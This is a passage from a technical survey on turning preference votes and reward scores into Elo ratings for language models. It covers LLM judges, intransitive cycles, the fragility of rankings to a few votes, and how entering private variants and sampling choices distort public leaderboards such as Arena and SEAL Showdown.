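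Converting average rewards to Elo points adds an error even when every prediction is right. Suppose A's answer scores 3 higher than B's on half of the prompts and 1 lower on the other half. The average difference is 1, or 174 points. But A wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, for an overall win rate of 61%, or a lead of only 78 points. A few large differences in reward can raise the average a lot, but each prompt can count for at most one win.

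In Bai and colleagues' comparison of successive versions of a policy, the ratings predicted from reward scores were well above the ones from crowdworkers' votes. The researchers suggest three causes:

- The reward model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the models under comparison wrote every earlier turn.
- Calibrated short steps may not add up to a calibrated long one. If a scores 2 more than b and b scores 2 more than c, the scale predicts that a beats c 98% of the time, and the true figure is probably lower.
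- The reward model may have overrated the answers of a policy trained to please it.

To separate these causes, the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This removed a significant part of the gap, so the different conversations were one cause. Recalculating the ratings from the reward model's picks instead of its average scores made little difference. The remaining gap is consistent with errors in the reward model, which matter most to a developer who wants to use the reward curve in place of votes during training.

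### Ratings from automatic judges

A language model used as a judge can rank models in nearly the right order but get the gaps between their Elo ratings wrong. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 64% of the time because A's are usually slightly better. A judge that detects the same small advantage more consistently might choose A's answers 76% of the time, which would double A's lead from 100 Elo points to 200.

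Kargi and Salinas found this kind of stretching with all eight of their judges. They rated each of the 55 models from the judges' verdicts and compared that rating with the one from human votes. The average error was 45.9 points. Strong models tended to be rated too high and weak ones too low.

They traced most of the problem to counting each comparison as a plain win or loss. Their judges grade each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, but a fit to wins and losses treats an average difference of 0.2 between two answers' grades the same as a difference of 6. The researchers instead counted each comparison as σ(βs) of a win, where s is that average difference, and chose β to match human votes between models other than the one under test. For most judges β was close to 0.5, so a difference of 1 counts as 0.62 of a win and a difference of 4 as 0.88. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and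 the order of the models hardly changed.

A bootstrap of the judge's verdicts cannot give an honest interval for the human rating. It shows how much the rating would vary with other comparisons, but the judge's own bias is present in every resample. Kargi and Salinas therefore use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors observed on earlier cases:

1. Take a group of models that have both a human rating and a rating from the judge.
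2. For each one, divide the size of the judge's error by the bootstrap standard error of the judge's rating.
3. Sort these ratios. With 27 models and a 90% target, pick the 26th smallest.
4. Multiply the chosen ratio by the new model's own standard error to get the margin on each side.

If the chosen ratio is 3 and the new model has a judge rating of 1540 with a standard error of 12, its interval is 1540 ± 36. The new model needs no human votes, though the 27 earlier models did.

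The researchers split the 55 models at random five times, using 27 to set the ratio and 28 to test the intervals. With graded wins, the typical margin ranged from ±37 to ±72 points, depending on the judge, and the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. With plain wins and losses, the typical margin ranged from ±66 to ±131. Even the narrowest of these margins is far too wide to separate models 5 or 10 points apart.

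The 90% guarantee assumes that a new model's ratio could as easily have come from any of the earlier models. A new family of models or a different mix of prompts can break that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across models, so the intervals could fail more often for one company's models, for instance if the judge favours models from its own family. Kargi and Salinas advise recalibrating before relying on the intervals in new conditions.

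### Comparing ratings from different leaderboards

Like a win rate, a rating has no absolute meaning. If every model on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same. Badanin points out that the chess network's ratings are not equivalent to those of the chess federation FIDE or the website Lichess, even though their scale is fixed to a well-known engine.

Voters' random mistakes also narrow the gaps between ratings. When voters agree on 63% of pairs, the mistakes that reduce a true win rate of 80% to 65% also shrink a lead of 241 points to 108. A 100-point gap therefore represents a larger difference in quality on a leaderboard whose voters are less consistent.

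Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues noticed that their starting models' ratings were closer together than those of comparable models in the company's earlier work. They attribute this mainly to no longer using top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, but say the crowdworkers or their expectations may also have changed.

The order of models can also change with the prompts. SciArena fits separate ratings for four groups of disciplines. In natural science, o3 scores 1185 and Claude 4.1 Opus scores 1155, but in the humanities and social sciences, o3 scores 1118 and Claude 4.1 Opus scores 1173. These differences are uncertain because there are only 341 votes for the Claude model across all four groups. If they held up, both rankings would be correct, since each describes a different set of questions.

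If two leaderboards share a model, adding a constant to every rating on one of them can give that model the same rating on both. This shift does not correct for differences in prompts or opponents, for less consistent voters, or for a judge that widens the gaps between ratings.

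## When one rating per model does not fit the votes

Ratings predict win rates correctly only if each model has a single strength that stays the same for every prompt, voter and opponent. Rating leads then add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. The same assumption rules out cycles, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The frozen pairs that Chen and colleagues followed give some evidence that strength is constant over time, but they do not show whether it is constant across prompts or people.

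### A cycle that ratings cannot represent

Suppose voters cast 100 votes on each pair of three models. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and C beats A 60–40, so each model wins 100 of its 200 votes. The Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's predicted total wins to its actual total. It therefore rates all three models equal, since equal ratings predict 50 wins for each model against each of the other two. The resulting prediction of 50% is wrong by 10 percentage points for every pair.

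More votes would narrow the confidence intervals around the three equal ratings, but the predictions would still be 10 percentage points off. Readers can't see this error on a leaderboard that publishes only ratings, but anyone with the vote counts can check for it by comparing observed and predicted wins for each pair. The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − predicted)² / predicted over the six counts, which is 12 here. If the Bradley-Terry model held, a value this large would occur about 0.05% of the time. The earlier example, with votes of 60–40, 70–30 and 75–25, gives about 0.2, which could easily occur by chance.

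### How consistent voters can produce a cycle

Votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a quarter of voters are programmers, who strongly prefer A to B and B to C, while the rest mildly prefer the models in the opposite order. Suppose also that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each group.

| Result | Programmers (25%) | Other visitors (75%) | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
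| A beats B | 90% | 40% | 52.5% |
| B beats C | 90% | 40% | 52.5% |
| C beats A | 1.2% | 69.2% | 52.2% |

The pooled votes form a cycle because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Programmers choose A over B 90% of the time, and although A's lead over C is twice as large, its win rate rises only to 98.8%. The other visitors' preference has more room to grow, from 60% for one step in their order to 69% for two. Because they also outnumber the programmers three to one, they decide the contest between A and C.

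Two groups of equal size could not produce this cycle if each followed a Bradley-Terry model, because the pooled majority would always favour the language model whose strengths in the two groups add up to more. A cycle is easier to produce with three equal groups. If they rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

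With an equal number of votes for each pair of models, a single fit to the votes of programmers and other visitors puts all three models within 2 Elo points of one another, although neither group rates them that closely. In separate fits, A leads C by 763 points among programmers, and C leads A by 141 points among the others.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such conflicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities for each pair and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They called the three verdicts non-transitive if no ranking could produce them. This definition covers full cycles and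 also milder conflicts, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models of very different strength, and on 8.5% for three of similar strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% however close the models were. These rates depend heavily on the tie category. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's rate for the models of similar strength fell from 8.5% to 2.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate never exceeded 2.0%.

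Position bias was also involved in most of the conflicts. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the three close models, it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and its preferences were non-transitive on only one of these. They were non-transitive on 67 of the other 588 instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs, but only one instruction supports that explanation for these three models.

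Changing the judge's prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced the non-transitive cases from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but raised the number of non-transitive cases to 153. *ELSPR* (2025) instead tries to remove inconsistent preferences from the data used to train a judge.

The full cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the win rates of 20 models over instructions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders. When they instead used a single verdict in random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. Even with both orders, the win rates departed slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4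 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of 33 Elo points.

If one strength per model explained every win rate, the choice of baseline would not affect the order of the models. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of ranks on average. Besides intransitivity, sampling error can contribute to this disagreement by reordering closely matched models.

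To address this, the researchers use a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, and then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain for ten times as many pairings (190 instead of 19). A version with fewer pairings matches each new model with opponents near its current rating, and needs about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20.

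### What the fit still gets right

Ratings can give a meaningful order even when their assumptions fail. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by average win rate. The proof starts from the fact that each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Dividing both by the number of votes per pair gives, for each model i,

Σ σ(θ_i − θ_j) = Σ W_ij,

where W_ij is i's observed win rate against j and the sums run over all of i's opponents. The right side is i's average win rate multiplied by the number of opponents. Since σ always increases, a model with a higher rating has a larger total on the left, a step that *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) sets out. It must therefore have a higher average win rate too. Nothing in the argument requires the votes to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

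In the cycle of 60–40 votes, every model has an average win rate of 50%, so equal ratings correctly describe how the models do against a randomly chosen rival. They are still wrong for someone choosing between A and B, because they predict an even split where the votes split 60–40.

If the number of votes varies from pair to pair, each term is multiplied by n_ij, the number of votes between i and j:

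Σ n_ij · σ(θ_i − θ_j) = Σ n_ij · W_ij.

The right side now depends on how often each model was compared with each opponent, so a model that was often compared with weak opponents may have more wins without having a higher average win rate. Suppose the site collects 1,000 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, with the same 60% win rates as before. The fit puts A 30 points above C, and C 30 points above B. If the 1,000 votes are on B against C instead, B comes first and C last. If they are on C against A, C comes first and A last. Each model's average win rate is 50% in all three cases, so the order depends only on how many votes the site collects on each pair.

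When the Bradley-Terry model holds, unequal sampling affects only the precision of the ratings. Chen and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) as evidence that Arena's rankings are sensitive to which models the site samples and how. Chiang and colleagues correct for unequal sampling by weighting Arena's votes, but this gives large weights to pairs with few votes, so random errors in those votes count for more.

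### Duplicate models and prompts

Even with equal sampling, a model's average win rate depends on which opponents are on the leaderboard. Suppose two exact copies of B join the 60% cycle, and every pair again receives the same number of votes. A beats all three versions of B, so its average win rate rises to 55%. C loses to all three, so its average falls to 45%, while B's stays at 50%. A's fitted rating is now 28 points above B's, and B's is 28 points above C's, although no voter's preferences have changed.

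Copies of a model can affect the ranking even if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because each copy collects its own random set of votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Two equally strong models each finish first half the time, but if a developer enters one of them twice, one of its two copies finishes first about two-thirds of the time. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can move their ratings up or down. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small, changing any model's chance of finishing first by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair.

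Repeated prompts can distort ratings in much the same way. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep adding whichever model would get the highest Elo rating. Each model had a level for every skill, and each prompt tested a mix of skills. Since the rating reflects average performance over the prompts, the fastest way to raise it was to improve at the most common skill. The models became increasingly specialised in the skills over-represented in the initial prompts. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse. The simulation demonstrates the incentive under simple assumptions, but not how strongly real developers respond to it.

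### Equilibrium ratings

Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a three-player game to make ratings insensitive to copies. One player picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model, and a "rebel" picks a model to challenge it. The king's payoff depends on the judge's verdict and ranges from −1 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win. The rebel receives the negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if it picked the same model as the king. The prompt player gets a higher payoff when the verdict is more decisive, whichever model wins.

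At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice probabilities. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by always picking that model while the other players kept to their equilibrium probabilities. This gain cannot be positive, so the highest possible rating is 0.

Adding copies of a model does not affect such a rating because the copies give a player no new option. In a simpler game, two players choose among the models in the 60% cycle, with no choice of prompt. At equilibrium, each player chooses each model with probability one-third. If two copies of B are added, the three versions of B have a combined probability of one-third. Every model still wins half the time against this mix, so all remain tied, whereas the average win rate put A first.

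Games with three players can have many equilibria, and copies of an option can affect which one the calculation selects. A common method starts by giving every option the same probability. If a player has two distinct options, and one appears nine times and the other once, the repeated option starts with 90% of the probability. Liu and colleagues use a measure that treats options with identical results as one, so each distinct option starts with 50%.

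Liu and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with 17 models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium ranking differed from the Elo ranking by only one or two places for a few models. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen substantially after 250 prompts had been added, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500 had been added. They caution that self-preference may have affected the results, since the judge was also one of the models tested. However, both methods used the same verdicts, so self-preference does not explain why only the Elo ranking changed. The method guarantees this stability only for exact copies, though near-copies changed the rankings gradually.

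Repeated prompts can accurately reflect demand, for example when many people ask for help with code. Zhang and Ranganath's prevalence-consistency condition requires an evaluator to count all of them. Equilibrium ratings violate that condition and depend mostly on a small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models. They are useful when someone may have duplicated prompts, by accident or on purpose, but an average is better when the prompts are a fair sample of real use.

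### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can also determine which model comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set was impractical because 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone.

The researchers instead estimated the effect of each vote on the gap between two models:

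1. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and started with the models closest together in the ranking.
2. They calculated how the gap between the two models would change if one vote counted slightly less, and repeated this for every vote.
3. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead.
4. They refitted the ratings without those votes to check that the order really changed.

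The refit makes every reported change exact. The search can still miss changes, because several votes may matter together even if none looks important alone. So even if the search finds no small set of votes that changes a ranking, the ranking may not be secure.

| Data | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
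| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and removing two votes swapped their order. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena-Nous 7B. The paper is inconsistent about which version led originally, but removing a model's losses can only raise its rating, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second. Unexpected losses have a large effect because the fit adds up the differences between actual and expected results. A loss to an equal opponent contributes −0.5, while a loss by a model with an expected score of 0.95 contributes −0.95.

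One prompt asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The voter preferred StripedHyena-Nous 7B's answer, which suggested general AI projects, many with no particular connection to C++. GPT-5.1 judged both rejected answers clearly better. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention. They may also have had reasons that can't be seen in the text.

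A lead that depends on two votes must be very small. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes, which gives its rating a 95% margin of about ±14 points against typical opponents. Removing two very unexpected losses would raise that rating by about half a point. The order of two models half a point apart is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and a confidence interval would already have shown this.

Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, in each of 100 runs, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing that many random votes therefore often had less effect than removing the two chosen votes. When they allowed models with overlapping bootstrap intervals to share a rank, they had to remove 29 votes to change the group in first place. Hays and colleagues report that as of March 2026 Arena did not allow ties in its ranks, even though the top model led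 the one in 20th place by 56 points and won only 58% of comparisons with it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions. But it compares only six models, and the wider gaps between them may matter as much. Without the votes involving Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes rather than 2. Without those involving any of the second- to fifth-placed models, it required removing 63, though the voters still came from the same public. In data on basketball games, where the result is not a matter of opinion, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

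### Separate ratings for categories and groups

Separate ratings for different groups of voters or kinds of prompts can show differences that a single rating hides. In the example with programmers and other visitors, fitting each group separately recovers both groups' preferences exactly, but this requires knowing which group each voter belongs to, which Arena's public data does not record. Prompts are easier to sort because the site has their text. A category rating still gives each model a single strength for the whole category, so a "coding" rating can hide differences between web development and C++.

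Splitting the votes also makes each rating less precise. If 4,600 votes give a margin of ±10 Elo points, dividing them equally among four categories gives ±20 points in each. On SciArena, Claude 4.1 Opus averaged about 85 votes per group of disciplines. Even if every other model's rating is exact, 85 votes give a margin of about ±74 points, wider than the model's 55-point lead over o3 in the humanities and social sciences.

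Combining the programmers' and other visitors' results requires weights, and the winner depends on whether Elo ratings or win rates are averaged. If each group is weighted by its size, averaging the Elo ratings puts A 85 points ahead of C, because the programmers prefer A so strongly. Averaging the win rates with the same weights puts C ahead with 52.2%, and this average correctly predicts how often voters in this mix would choose each model.

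Someone who knows their own mix of prompts can use category ratings to estimate how often one model would beat another for them. SciArena's ratings imply that o3 wins 54% of comparisons with Claude 4.1 Opus in natural science and 42% in the humanities and social sciences. If those figures are right, o3 would win about 52% of comparisons for a researcher who asks 80% of their questions about natural science and the rest about the humanities and social sciences. With the proportions reversed, it would win about 45%.

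## How entry, sampling and tuning for votes distort public leaderboards

The calculations so far took the list of models and the votes as given. On a public leaderboard, developers choose which models to enter and the operator chooses which pairs visitors see. Both choices can change the ratings. The best-documented case is Arena, formerly LMArena and originally Chatbot Arena, the name used in earlier sections.

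### Arena in 2026

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Visitors vote on pairs of unnamed models. They can also compare two models they pick by name, but votes on named models do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

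Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of appearing in a pair, though Arena may show new and leading ones more often. Every pair includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of pairs contain only public models. The rest can include an unreleased model under a codename. A public model joins the ranking after at least 1,000 votes, which give a margin of error of about ±22 points.

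Arena publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its method and part of its data, including prompts, votes and the names of the models compared. It privately sends developers the results of tests on their unreleased models, and shares conversations with them to help improve the models.

LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026. The company therefore has a financial interest in pleasing companies whose models it ranks, though this conflict of interest is not evidence that payment changes a rank. Outsiders can rerun the published code on the published votes, but they cannot check the votes that the company keeps private.

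### Picking the best of 27

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model, and Arena lets them test these before choosing one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March. They identified the developers by asking the unnamed models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

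Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, which takes about 4,800 votes per variant. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 99% chance that at least one rating is more than 5 points too high. The largest error is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the best variant's score is 10 points too high on average. Keeping only the highest score creates this bias, even though each measurement is unbiased.

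| Variants tested | Expected excess with 4,800 votes each | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 24.7 |

If the variants differ in strength, choosing the highest score also tends to find a model that voters like more. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is still 5. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, and the best of 27 is expected to score about 22 points above the average variant. Of that lead, 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, is real, and the other 4 to 5 points are luck.

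New votes on the chosen variant reduce the part of its lead that came from luck without reducing any real lead. In the example with equal variants, adding 4,800 new votes to the original 4,800 would reduce the expected excess from 10 points to 5. Using only the new votes would remove it.

Singh et al. and LMArena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best. In Singh et al.'s simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average, although one summary in their paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

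These figures rest on different assumptions. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error would be far smaller than that after a few thousand votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. Arena's figure is close to what sampling error alone would produce. With 50 equal variants and 3,000 votes for each, the method used for the table gives 14 points, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties counted as half a win.

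The researchers also entered one of Cohere's models twice under different codenames. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not differ significantly. LMArena is correct, since each interval is about ±21 points, but a developer free to publish either score could still pick 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

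In its first response to the paper, Arena emphasised that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that this does not address the selection problem, because a developer can see the private scores of all its variants before deciding which to release. The public also doesn't see how the other variants scored.

### Battle shares and retired models

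How often Arena shows a model affects how precise its rating is and how much data its developer receives. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models unusually rarely.

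"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google received 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on some days, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

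LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. In the revised paper, the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is now small. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve visitors' experience. Large companies often have several of these models.

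A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to the model, while one whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Developers can also collect more prompts by entering private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also retires older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

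Retiring a model does little harm if the prompts stay similar, because the Bradley-Terry fit can compare old and new models through shared opponents. But Arena's prompts changed; the share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons in Russian and 50% of the rest would gain about 20 points from that change, unless Arena had already retired it. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed left all four ranked incorrectly.

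Retiring models could also split them into groups with no votes between them, and the fit cannot put such groups on a common scale. The researchers showed this in a simulation, which does not establish that Arena's own votes have split this way.

### Training on Arena's data

To measure how much Arena's data helps a developer, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying the share of examples from Arena but not the length of the run. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

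| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which far exceeds the margin of error for 500 prompts. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment does not measure a gain in Arena's human votes. Arena-Hard scores correlate closely with Arena ratings across models in general, but the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on Arena's own data.

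Training on past prompts could still help a model win human votes, partly because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Developers can also use the data indirectly, for instance to decide how much coding or mathematics to train on.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. The scores are limited evidence for this, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without learning more facts. Testing the model on open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have better shown whether the improvement carried over.

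### Changes to Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. They also asked it to retire equal shares of proprietary and open models, to sample more often the pairs whose results are most uncertain, and to list every retired model.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It pointed out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also argued that developers and the public benefit when private tests help a developer find its best model.

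Arena has since changed some of its rules. As of April 2026, it keeps a public list of retired models and states that all developers may test several variants, subject to its system's constraints. Whenever a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The rule doesn't specify a number. The original plan required 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

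The sampling rule also changed. Under LMArena's earlier policy, models with higher or more uncertain scores were more likely to appear, whereas the April 2026 policy makes the chance "typically uniform". Arena has not adopted the two proposals aimed most directly at selection, so developers can still withdraw unreleased models, scores from private tests remain unpublished, and there is no fixed limit on variants. Although new votes can correct a lucky score, developers can still choose the variant that voters like most.

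Coordinated voting is another known risk. Arena says its safeguards against it include detecting malicious users, blocking bots, limiting votes per IP address and removing duplicate prompts.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" instead of the one it released for download. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

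Arena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users saw to unfinished implementations.

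Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the difference between second and 32nd place. Some of the 27 private variants may have scored well by luck, but the two ranks belong to different models, and Meta had customised the higher-ranked one to win votes. New votes on that experimental version would probably have confirmed that visitors liked it. Style control moved it only from second to fifth, so it kept most of its advantage.

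The gain in votes was therefore probably real, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one voters had rated. Under the current rules, a developer who lists a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

Even a rating of the released version may not predict how well it does other work. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, that version ranked 15th of 101 models on a broad index of capabilities when it came out. But The Decoder reports that on a test of understanding long stories, it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena's voters could not have noticed this weakness, because the site then limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English. Since these tests covered only the released version,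 we can't tell from them whether tuning for votes made the experimental version worse at such tasks.

### Why Scale's leaderboard gives a different order

In September 2025 Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. Its voters are Scale's own contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they vote without pay but get free access to leading models.

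Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how Showdown collects votes. While a contributor is chatting with a model, the site occasionally offers a blind comparison between that model's next answer and another model's. The contributor can decline before seeing either answer. Arena instead usually draws both models itself, and its visitors know in advance that they will be comparing answers. Scale verifies its users and limits each to one account. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree.

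The prompts also differ. Singh and colleagues report that Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, while coding makes up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Scale AI found that versions of Claude that "think", or write out intermediate reasoning before answering, did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Thinking versions therefore gain less on a leaderboard where most prompts are easy.

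Showdown's style correction accounts for how long an answer takes to load, unlike the versions of Arena's style control described earlier. Users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

Such differences can have a large effect. In March 2026, GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, was 24th of 26 models on Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard, 12 places below Claude Opus 4.1 without thinking. Two months earlier, the two models had been only 3 points apart on SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about the scientific literature. The voters and prompts differed, and the reasoning settings may have too. The released version of Maverick, however, ranked low on both Arena and Showdown, where it shared last place.

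Voters' ages alone can change the order of a leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared rankings across demographic groups. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked first among older people. On Showdown, 58% of users are under 35, so a site with older voters could rank the same models differently even if both sites measured their voters' preferences accurately.

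Scale also has a stake in the results. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* notes that Meta, whose models Scale ranks, invested $14.3 billion in the company. Maverick's low position gives no sign of favouritism, but a single model is weak evidence. Scale's rules on data are stricter than Arena's. It has promised not to share with outside parties the votes behind the ranking, or similar data from the previous 60 days, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model for its voters.

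## How KL divergence is defined, estimated and used as a penalty or a budget

Unlike a win rate or an Elo rating, a policy's KL divergence does not depend on voters or opponents. For one prompt x, it is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ π(y | x) · ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and the sum runs over every possible answer y. Each term is the log-ratio of the two probabilities for one answer, weighted by how often the policy gives that answer.

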